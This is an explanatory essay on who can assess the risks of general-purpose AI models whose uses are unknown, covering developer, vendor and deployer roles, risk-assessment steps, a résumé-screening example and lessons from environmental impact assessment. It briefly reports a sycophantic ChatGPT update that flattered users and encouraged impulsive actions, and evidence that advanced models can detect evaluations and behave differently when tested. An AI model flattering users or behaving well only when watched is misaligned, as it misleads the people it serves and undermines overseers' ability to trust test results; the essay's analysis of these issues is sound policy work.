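# Who can carry out risk assessments for general-purpose AI models whose downstream uses are unknown

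## General-purpose models, the parties who build and use them, and what a risk assessment is

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that other organisations can build into many products. Well-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini, the large language models behind popular chatbots. The same model may summarise patients' notes in a hospital and sort job applications for a supermarket chain, and the company that trained it may never hear of either use. Risk assessment means identifying the harms that something might cause, estimating how likely and severe they are, and judging whether they are acceptable. Most risk assessment methods were developed for things with a known purpose, such as aircraft and medical devices. Developers release general-purpose models before anyone knows everything people will use them for, which makes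 it hard to tell who is in a position to assess their risks.

### The model and the system

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces general-purpose AI as a regulatory concept to the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and Council have since amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under *Article 3* of the Act, a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems, regardless of how the company sells or releases it. The definition includes, but is not limited to, models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without a human label for each example, for instance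 by predicting the next word of a text. It excludes models that a company uses solely for research or prototyping before release.

"Significant generality" has no precise cutoff, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rough numerical test. A model meets it if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. The test is only indicative. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model that passes the threshold but specialises in transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting or gaming falls outside the definition if it lacks broader abilities.

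A transcription model turns speech into text. A clinic and a call centre may both buy it, but they would agree that a mistake is a wrong word. An assessor can therefore collect recordings, count the wrong words and ask what harm each one does. The assessor can't start this way with a general-purpose model, because what counts as a mistake depends on the task that somebody later gives it.

According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The resulting system may also be general-purpose, like a chatbot that will discuss anything, or it may use the general-purpose model for a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

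The added components can change the result a good deal. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 job roles, with known differences in qualifications, and asked for verdicts in six formats. Numerical scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. Names associated with race, ethnicity or caste made little or no difference in any model. The team concluded that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. They built the résumés themselves and did not follow real hires, so the experiment is better evidence about differences between set-ups than about how well any employer's tool works.

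### Three parties to one hiring tool

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software vendor builds a résumé-screening product on that model. The vendor trains the model further on old job adverts and applications, writes the instructions the model receives with each résumé, and adds software that turns the model's output into a ranking. A hospital group buys the product to hire nurses. It enters its job requirements and sets a score below which no recruiter reads the application.

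The company that trains the model is the developer, the vendor is a modifier, and the hospital group is the deployer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls modifiers "downstream developers". They either fine-tune another actor's model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset, or alter it in other ways, such as surrounding it with software that structures its work. A business that uses a model unchanged is not a modifier. One organisation can hold several roles, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model for its own recruitment would be both modifier and deployer. The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever places a model or a system on the market under its own name, which covers both the developer and the vendor.

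The developer knows how it trained the model, on what data, and how the model performed in the developer's tests. It also decides who gets access and on what terms. It does not know what the vendor will change or who will apply for the nursing jobs, and with many customers it would struggle to find out. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. They doubt that a developer could predict the risks of every modification.

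The vendor knows its own product and controls the instructions, the further training and the ranking, but it knows less about the underlying model. This matters because modifying a model can have unintended side effects. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. A vendor that does not know how the developer made the model safe may not think to check whether its own changes have made the model less safe.

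The hospital group knows the jobs, the applicants and, eventually, which of its hires did well. It chooses the product, the cut-off and how much a recruiter reviews, but it cannot inspect how the product works internally. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulation and found that employers often receive only high-level summaries of the tools they buy. Applicants can complain or contest a decision, but they see neither the scores nor the criteria, and some do not know that software screened them.

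Harm can also come from how the parts are combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser, the program that extracts facts from the document. It may show no bias when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and cut-off. Suppose the parser records a career break as missing data, the ranking treats missing data as missing experience, and the hospital's cut-off is high. Women who took time off to raise children would then miss the cut-off more often than men, although nobody designed a step to exclude them.

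Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. Their evidence, a literature review and a reading of three sets of rules, does not fully support this claim. Roy and colleagues tested a complete screening set-up, but they had designed it themselves and could rearrange it freely, which an outsider assessing a commercial product cannot do.

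A current American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, involves the same division of roles. Job applicants allege that screening features sold by Workday, a maker of personnel software, discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiff alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. These are the defendant's arguments, not findings of the court. If customers do configure the features themselves, an assessment of the software as sold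 would miss the settings that each employer chose.

### What a risk assessment consists of

*Risk management* (2018), a general standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 31000, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Treatment and monitoring then complete the wider process of risk management. ISO's notion of risk includes opportunities, whereas in safety work and in the EU AI Act, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

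To identify a risk, the assessor describes what could go wrong, how, and for whom. In the hiring case, one risk would be that the tool marks down career breaks and so rejects too many women.

Analysis estimates the size of this risk. The hospital group could run last year's applications through the tool and count how many men and women it passes to a recruiter. It might find that the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women with comparable qualifications. The group also has to judge severity separately. A rejected applicant loses the chance of a job, and nobody is likely to notice the error because no recruiter reads applications below the cut-off.

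Evaluation compares the result with a criterion that the assessor should have set beforehand. One such criterion is the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. Under this rule, if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, the employer must show that the procedure is job-related and necessary. Here the ratio is 35 to 50, or 70 per cent, so the tool fails. A ratio of 85 per cent would have passed, but it would not have proved the tool fair. Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that it is unclear whether the rule applies at the screening stage or only to final hires.

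Treatment means doing something about the risk. The vendor might correct the parser. The hospital might lower the cut-off, have recruiters read a sample of rejected applications, or stop using the tool. Monitoring means repeating the count later, because the developer may replace the model and the vendor may change the ranking while the product keeps its name.

People often use three other terms for parts of this work or for related activities. An impact assessment is a documented study, made before a decision, of how a project or system will affect people or the environment. It usually covers more than a risk assessment, including the effects of a system working as planned, such as recruiters losing part of their job, and its findings can be used in the analysis step.

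An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard, usually once there is something to inspect. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study of 116 of these audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. The rule also leaves unclear whether "the tool" means the parser, the ranking or the entire chain. A product can pass an audit and still cause a harm that the standard does not cover.

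A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, without reference to a particular use. Developers of the most advanced models rely heavily on such tests. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a capability test can't measure risk by itself, because risk also depends on who uses the model, with what safeguards and in what setting. Testers may also give a model fewer tools or fewer attempts than later users will, and so underestimate its abilities. The hospital group can take mild reassurance from a high score in reading comprehension, but can't use it to answer the question about career breaks.

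### Where the developer gets stuck

The identifying step normally begins with a use. Ziosi and colleagues show that the main standards call for an organisation to state first what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. Established techniques also start there. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a process with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", looking for deviations from the design intent. The hospital group could do this in an afternoon, by asking what would happen if a résumé contained no dates or if far more people applied than expected. The developer could not, because it has no design intent at that level of detail.

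Acceptance criteria have the same problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The limit can be set per flight-hour because aircraft have a known use, flying. General-purpose models have no equivalent unit, so developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which they add safeguards.

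A developer can foresee some of a model's uses. The European Commission expects developers to document a model's intended tasks and acceptable uses for those who build on it, and any developer of a language model can foresee that somebody will screen résumés with it. But the developer cannot foresee the particular parser, cut-off and applicants involved, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that many serious harms emerge only after a model is integrated into a specific system. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless give a reason to doubt some writers' conclusion that nobody can assess a model apart from its uses: training establishes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. The hospital group, for example, would have no occasion to discover that the model behind its hiring tool can also help someone attack a computer network.

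"Who can assess the risks?" thus covers four questions, which have different answers in the hiring case. One is who has the knowledge, which is divided among the developer, the vendor and the hospital group. Another is who is independent. The developer and the vendor want to sell, and the hospital group wants to fill posts cheaply. An outside auditor may have no such stake, but usually has limited access to the software and the training data.

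Parties also differ in their power to obtain the evidence and act on the result. The hospital can switch the tool off but cannot make the developer open its records. Public bodies often lack this power too. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which include the EU but not the United States or China, almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on what it found. Finally, a party may have a legal or contractual duty to assess, whether or not it can do so well. New York's audit rule places that duty on the employer alone, and the vendor may cite trade secrets and decline to take part.

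## What can be assessed before the uses are known

A developer assessing a model before release has to guess how people will use it. Some guesses are safe, such as that people will ask a chatbot about their health. A similar difficulty has long existed in product law and environmental law, where the test is what a careful party could have foreseen. Under that test, a use is intended if the provider offers the product for it, reasonably foreseeable if a careful party could have anticipated it, whether or not anyone intended it, and unforeseeable otherwise.

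### Three hard cases

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A provider could therefore turn an intended use into a misuse by changing its description of the system, even if the software stays the same.

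The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder, although they are not binding. They concern "high-risk" uses, the Act's term for uses in sensitive areas such as recruitment. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose includes these uses if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service does not exclude it if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing.

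The hiring tool is an easy case as long as a vendor sells it for hiring. The case is harder if the hospital group buys no such tool and a recruiter pastes applications into a general office assistant. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, published by CEE Legal Matters, gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but an employee does so anyway. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, so the employer could take on a provider's duties without noticing. The ban may matter a good deal in deciding who is responsible, but for risk assessment it mainly shows that Microsoft foresaw the use.

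Medical advice is harder to assess in advance, because the prediction that people will ask about their health is so general. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its staff had tested the model's answers to questions about health and suicide before release. They had also discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process contained no test for it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it.

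OpenAI added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. The company had foreseen both health questions and sycophancy, but it had not tested for sycophancy in response to health questions, such as when someone wants encouragement to stop taking a medicine. This was a failure to test for a known problem more than a failure of foresight. The case also shows that a marginal use can become common after release, which makes any assessment done at release out of date.

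The intended use of a coding model and its foreseeable misuse can involve the same operation. Suppose a developer sells a model for finding and repairing faults in software. Using it to break into a network is clearly outside the intended purpose, but also clearly foreseeable. Defenders and intruders both have to find a fault before they can repair or exploit it. The difference is whether the software's owner has given permission, which can't be determined from the code. The developer can test how well the model finds and exploits faults, but not how many customers are intruders.

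Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms, divided their harms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. Sandvig feared that the unforeseeable group is "quite large", which would limit what an assessor could anticipate, because many scandals involved results that nobody would have wanted. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since people often foresee things they don't want. For example, the fact that OpenAI did not want a sycophantic chatbot doesn't show that it couldn't have foreseen one.

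Whether a harm is foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) notes that specific outcomes may be unforeseeable even when the general area of use is predictable. In the hiring case, the developer can foresee discrimination but not the parser's error with career breaks. The law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, so a court's choice between these descriptions could decide a case.

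### The argument against regulating the model

Wang and colleagues think that the general-purpose model is the wrong thing to regulate. They start from older AI systems, each built for one task. Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or prospective tenants always helps somebody make a decision about a person. It therefore raises much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability in each field, and one set of rules can cover all of it. Their argument that this fails for general-purpose models can be put as follows:

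Premise 1: People can adapt one general-purpose model, by instructing it or training it further, to a vast range of tasks.

Different tasks raise different concerns. Hiring raises concerns about discrimination, writing children's stories about age-appropriateness and creative rights, legal drafting about invented citations and confidentiality, and programming about security flaws.

Premise 3: A rule that applies to the model whatever its use must leave out the details that give rise to these concerns.

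The features a model keeps across all its uses are mostly technical, such as its size or the computation used to train it, and these are poor indicators of harm.

Conclusion: Rules for models tend to be broad in scope but shallow in substance. Regulators should generally aim at applications and their consequences.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. In support of the fourth, Wang and colleagues point out that a threshold for training computation may exclude a misinformation bot and include a harmless climate model. Thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Companies can also design products to avoid them. When EU law singled out crops made with recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops were commercially similar and fell outside the legislation,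 but their risks may be as great or greater.

Even so, the fourth premise is the weakest. A model may carry more than its size and computation from one use to another, such as a tendency to invent facts or to agree with users, and the developer can measure both tendencies. Wang and colleagues would class scores on such tests as technical proxies too. But a rate of invented facts is much closer to a harm than a count of arithmetic operations is, so the objection to compute thresholds does not automatically extend to it. The argument is also about what to regulate. A model could be a poor target for a rule and still be worth testing, unless the tests are uninformative, which Wang and colleagues argue separately.

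### What a test loses without a task

Suppose the vendor had built its hiring tool the older way, as a single-task system. It would have collected, say, 50,000 past applications, each labelled with whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview. It would have trained the system on 45,000 of them and held back the other 5,000. It would then have evaluated the system by running it on those 5,000 and counting how often its prediction matched the label.

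Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make this kind of test useful. It has a clear target, since the system exists to predict the label. It has a bounded scope, because the system will only ever receive applications of this type. And it is reproducible: another evaluator with the same data and the same measure will get the same result. (A high score would still only show that the system repeats the recruiters' past decisions, including the unfair ones. Wang and colleagues accept that testing single-task systems has problems of its own.)

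A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words, but nobody buys it to do that, so evaluators have no single target task to test. They pick broad abilities such as reasoning or language understanding and write questions, often multiple-choice, meant to test them. These questions often bear little resemblance to what people do with the models. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that static tests reveal little about performance in real settings or about downstream effects.

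Unknown uses also limit what a test score can show. A test set is a sample, and a sample supports conclusions only about the population it comes from. Nobody can describe the population of requests that a general-purpose model will receive, so a score of 90 per cent means only that the model correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions the testers thought of.

Results are reproducible in the narrow sense that a second laboratory can put the same questions to the same model with the same settings. The result does not carry over once somebody changes the instructions or trains the model further. Wang and colleagues report that the same model can then behave very differently on what looks like the same task. The effect of résumé order in Roy and colleagues' experiment is an example. A newer problem is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. *AI's Measurement Trap*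 (Gasser et al., 2026) reports direct evidence that the most advanced models can become aware of an evaluation and detect its purpose, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

All three losses stem from what Wang and colleagues, following Selbst and others, call the "framing trap", which is testing software without the people, rules and institutions that surround it. An evaluator of a single-task system can escape the trap by widening the test, for example to include the recruiter who reads the scores. A general-purpose model tested by itself has no definite surroundings to include, because they differ with each use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, starts from the problem that fairness is inherently contextual but the context of a general-purpose model is missing. For example,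 the four-fifths rule needs two groups of applicants and a cut-off, which the developer does not have.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". Wang and colleagues use the bill as an example, objecting that such an assessment ignores how people and organisations would use the model. The example is awkward because the bill dealt with catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons, and they make an exception for catastrophes in their own argument.

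### Whether safety is a property of the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety aren't meaningful until a context is specified.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the recipient to a harmful website. The email may say only that a deadline is near and the details are behind a link. Marketing departments send such messages every day. The harmful part is the website, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Disinformation works similarly, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

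They extend the argument to biological weapons. They say that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions, so a developer would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain that it could not help.

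This is less convincing than the phishing case. Even without certainty, a developer could refuse the small share of requests that are most useful to an attacker and accept some loss to legitimate researchers. And the claim that the hard parts lie in the laboratory is not reassuring if a model can talk a novice through laboratory work, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge is possible. Experiments can test how much a model helps with that work, and the answer depends much more on the model than on any product built on it.

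Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They make exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children, and for overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. So even these critics would let a developer test the chatbot asked about chest pain, which is one of the hardest cases for the law on intended purpose.

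They still want developers to look for dangerous abilities. They recommend that red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to misuse a model, find out what attackers could now achieve. This is a capability evaluation, but its purpose is to help others prepare defences rather than to decide whether the model is safe.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. This is surely right, but it leaves open which measures belong where.

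### Capability-based and use-based risks

One way to sort risks is by what the danger depends on. A capability-based risk exists because a model can do something dangerous, whatever product it is in. A use-based risk comes from a particular use, often an ordinary and legitimate one, and its size depends on how, where and how often people use the model.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists four capability-based risks that the EU's draft code of practice for developers singled out: large-scale cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous models. General ability is a poor guide to any of them. A model may be very capable without being very dangerous, and one that falls short of the best on general tests may still be good at helping with an attack. Vanschoren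 therefore recommends separate tests for each danger, written with biologists or security specialists. These tests partly make up for the lack of a clear target in general-purpose evaluation, because they check something specific, such as whether the model can help a novice grow a particular pathogen.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, describe a risk that comes from a model's wide use rather than from dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot tended to argue against AI regulation whenever somebody raised it, one conversation would hardly matter, but millions could shift public opinion. Any reasonably capable model can have such a bias, which can cause harm without anyone misusing the model. Röttger and colleagues expect harms from wide use to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. However, they think harms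 from wide use are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree on how likely or how severe the capability-based risks are.

For capability-based risks, it is practical to begin with the developer because only the developer can change the model for everyone. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, or trains the model to refuse certain requests, every product built on the model starts with that protection. The vendor can restrict only its own hiring tool, which a would-be attacker would not be using. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, as Williams and colleagues noted, and a developer that publishes a model for download can't recall the copies.

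Wang and colleagues accept most of this. As a last resort, they would allow rules aimed at the technology itself, such as rules for models, under three conditions. Rules about conduct and consequences must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology. The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. Their example for the first condition is nuclear power, where punishing someone after a meltdown would not prevent it. They suggest that catastrophic risks from AI, including help with biological weapons, may justify such rules. Résumé screening would not meet the conditions, because discrimination law already applies to the employer's decision whatever technology the employer uses.

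Their example for the second condition is sexual imagery of real people made without consent, for which they consider mandatory filters in image generators a candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor at first listed such images as an exception to their own thesis. They withdrew the example because a developer cannot tell from a request whether the person pictured consented, and so can only refuse all nudity. Many developers do, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worthwhile tradeoff. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because both depend on how much legitimate use a developer would block by refusing a whole class of requests. Many developers accept that loss for nudity, but it would be too great for email.

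According to the Center for Data Innovation, three American states and the EU now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the EU law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

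### One failure rate, two uses

A small calculation shows how much of a use-based risk lies outside the model. Expected harm is the sum, over all uses, of three quantities multiplied together:

expected harm = sum over uses of (volume × failure rate × severity)

Volume is how often people use the model for the task, the failure rate is the share of those occasions when it fails, and severity is the average harm per failure. Suppose a developer measures a failure rate of 1 per cent on a test of reading and summarising documents. A supermarket uses the model to suggest recipes from its customers' shopping lists, and the vendor's customers use it to screen job applications. The figures below are invented, and severity is in euros only so that the two uses can be compared.

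| Per month (invented figures) | Recipe suggestions | Résumé screening |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1,000,000 requests | 100,000 applications |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Number of failures | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Severity of one failure | €0.10 (a wasted moment) | €1,000 (a lost chance of a job) |
| Expected harm | €1,000 | €1,000,000 |

The model and its failure rate are the same in both uses, but the harm differs by a factor of a thousand. The use with fewer failures causes more harm, so a developer that only counted errors would focus on the less harmful use.

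Average severity can also mislead. If one recipe failure in 10,000 exposes a customer with an allergy to nuts and leads to a hospital stay costing €10,000, the developer's test would count it as one more wrong answer, but it would raise the monthly harm from recipes from €1,000 to about €11,000.

So far the example has assumed a constant failure rate of 1 per cent, which is generous. Suppose instead that all the documents in the developer's test had complete dates, but that 30 per cent of real applicants have a career break or a foreign qualification. The tool wrongly rejects 8 per cent of these applicants and 1 per cent of the others, which makes 2,400 + 700 = 3,100 wrongful rejections. The overall rate is now 3.1 per cent and the expected harm is €3.1 million, although the model is unchanged. More than three quarters of the errors fall on the 30 per cent of applicants with a career break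 or a foreign qualification. If recruiters then read the rejected applications and reverse half of the wrongful rejections, the harm falls to €1.55 million, again without any change to the model.

Capability-based risks fit the same formula, with attempted attacks in place of ordinary requests, but the probability is much harder to estimate. If a model raises the monthly chance of an attack that would cost €10 billion by one in 10,000, it adds €1 million of expected harm, as much as the résumé screening in the table. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the expected harm is €10 million, and if it is one in a million, €10,000. Wang and colleagues observe that there is little or no historical data on catastrophes, which makes it nearly impossible to assign a precise probability. The expected harm is then little better than a guess, so it makes more sense to assess whether the model has the dangerous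 ability at all.

### What a developer can estimate

Total volume is the easiest term for a developer to estimate. Röttger and colleagues found that whoever runs a chatbot can readily count its users. Counting becomes unreliable when other companies build products on the model, because one paying customer may serve a great many people. In the hiring case, the developer sees only the vendor's account. Röttger and colleagues propose that every organisation offering access to a model above a certain scale report its number of users, so that an authority could add them up. This total would still omit the job applicants, because it covers only people who interact with a model directly. It excludes those who merely receive an automated decision, since otherwise almost everyone on the internet would count. That exclusion is reasonable for measuring reach, but an estimate of harm in hiring would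 leave out the people who bear most of it.

The developer also needs to know the volume of each use, but before release it can only forecast this, perhaps from how an earlier model was used. OpenAI's experience with personal advice suggests that such forecasts can be out of date within a year.

The developer can contribute most to estimating the failure rate. It can measure how often a model invents facts, gives way to a user's opinion or misreads a document, and repeat the measurement with different instructions to see how much the rate changes. For foreseeable uses, it can build a rough imitation, such as a mock screening exercise with résumés that contain career breaks. These tests give a range of failure rates for the set-ups the developer tried. Those set-ups do not include the vendor's further training or the hospital group's cut-off, so the real rate may lie outside the range.

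For most uses, the developer cannot estimate severity. The harm from wrongly rejecting a job applicant, for example, depends on whether a recruiter reviews the decision and whether the applicant has other offers. Capability-based risks are the exception, because the harm would be enormous in almost any setting and specialists can at least describe its scale. The developer can measure what the model would contribute to an attack and compare that with what an attacker could do using older models or a search engine, a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. It cannot tell how many people would attempt an attack or how good the defences are.

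The sum also depends on which uses are listed. An unforeseen use has no row in the table, and readers can easily mistake a missing row for a zero. Tests of general tendencies offer some protection, since a model that often invents facts will probably do so in unforeseen uses too. Otherwise, assessors can fill in the row only after somebody has started using the model that way. Even for a foreseen use, the figures have to come from different organizations. The developer of the model behind the hiring tool could find out how often the model misreads a résumé with missing dates, but only the hospital group can count how many of its applicants send one.

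## What environmental impact assessment offers and where it stops

Environmental law often has to split one assessment among organisations that each have part of the information it needs. A government planning a road network knows roughly how many roads it wants, but not which wetlands they will cross or what people will build beside them. Environmental impact assessment has dealt with this problem since the United States adopted the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1970. Most countries now have some form of environmental impact assessment, and many proposals for assessing algorithms borrow its procedure.

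### The steps of a review

The proposed Uinta Basin Railway shows how the procedure works. A coalition of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile line connecting the basin to the national rail network, so that its crude oil could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The coalition needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railway lines.

A review starts with screening, in which the agency decides how much study a project needs. Agencies keep lists of routine actions that need almost no study, such as minor building repairs. In doubtful cases, the agency writes a short assessment to find out whether significant effects are likely. If they are, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, as the Board did for the railway. The statement is a full study of those effects and of feasible alternatives.

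In scoping, the agency asks other public bodies and local residents about their concerns, then decides which effects the study will examine, and over what area and period. For a railway, the effects might include noise, damage to streams and collisions with wildlife. An effect left out at this stage will probably get little attention later. The legal dispute over the railway was largely about whether the study should have covered the oil wells at one end and the refineries at the other.

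The agency also compares alternatives. The Board considered three routes and the option of building nothing. Building nothing is the baseline, since a project's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Because nobody can observe both, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, call the assessment of impacts "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". For the hospital group's hiring tool, the baseline would be recruiters reading every application themselves, with whatever prejudices and lapses of attention they had.

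Specialists then predict the effects of each alternative. An engineer might use expected oil output to estimate the number of trains per day, and an acoustics specialist might use that number to estimate noise at the nearest house. Any error in the train forecast carries over into the noise estimate. The agency publishes a draft, invites public comments and responds to them in the final version. The Board's final statement on the railway ran to more than 3,600 pages.

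NEPA is purely procedural, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) explains. An agency has to study and report the harm a project would do, but may approve it anyway. The Board approved the railway in 2021.

The last step is monitoring, which means checking the predictions against what happens once the project is running. In the United States, an agency can make monitoring a condition of approval, but NEPA itself does not require it. The EU has required monitoring of a project's significant adverse effects since it revised its rules in 2014. Anyone who copied NEPA for general-purpose models would have to strengthen monitoring most, because many of the models' uses appear only after release.

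### Who does the work

The organisation that wants to build, called the sponsor, describes the project and supplies most of the facts about it. A public agency takes responsibility for the study and makes the decision. A consulting firm usually works with them because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, companies and regulators often lack some of the specialists a study needs, such as archaeologists. In the Board's cases, the sponsor commonly pays the consultant while the Board's staff direct the work.

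The consultant therefore takes instructions from one organisation and money from another. A firm that often found reasons to stop projects might struggle to win its next contract, even if no sponsor ever asked it to change a study. In 2023 Congress told agencies to let sponsors prepare their own studies under supervision. Agencies can also have a stake in the project. When the US Forest Service plans a timber sale, it is the sponsor, the assessor and the decision-maker.

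Metcalf and colleagues analyse these arrangements using a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under this definition, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, which can question the explanation and impose consequences. In the railway case, the counties were the actor and the Board was the forum. In a human rights impact assessment, a company commissions a study of its own effects and then decides which findings to act on, so it is both actor and forum. A developer that assesses its own model and then decides whether to release it is in much the same position.

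Metcalf and colleagues also write that NEPA empowers agencies to demand changes to harmful projects, but this overstates what a procedural law does. The Board can refuse a railway or attach conditions because of its licensing role. An impact assessment law for AI would likewise need to be paired with a separate power of this kind, or a developer could document a serious risk and release the model anyway.

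### Tiering

Tiering is the part of environmental review closest to the general-purpose problem. An agency first makes one broad assessment of a programme, then a narrower one for each project within it. In 2012 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the American West, completed a review of solar power in six south-western states. It could study what solar plants have in common, such as their demand for land and water and the harm they do to desert wildlife, without knowing which companies would apply to build there, on which plots or with what equipment.

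The bureau marked out zones where it preferred companies to build, excluded other land and listed protective measures for future plants. When companies later applied to build in a zone near Las Vegas, the review of each plant could start from the broad study and focus on the site. Under the 2023 amendments to NEPA, an agency could rely on a broad review for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information affected its analysis. After that, the agency had to re-evaluate the review before relying on it again.

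Applied to AI, the developer would write the broad assessment, and modifiers and deployers would write the narrower ones. The hiring tool would have three tiers:

| Assessor | Question | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How does the model treat a résumé with missing dates? | Error rates, the set-ups it tested, uses it advises against |
| Vendor | Do the parser and the ranking mark down career breaks? | Known weaknesses, settings it has tested |
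| Hospital group | Does the cut-off reject more women than men with comparable qualifications? | Selection rates, sent back to the vendor |

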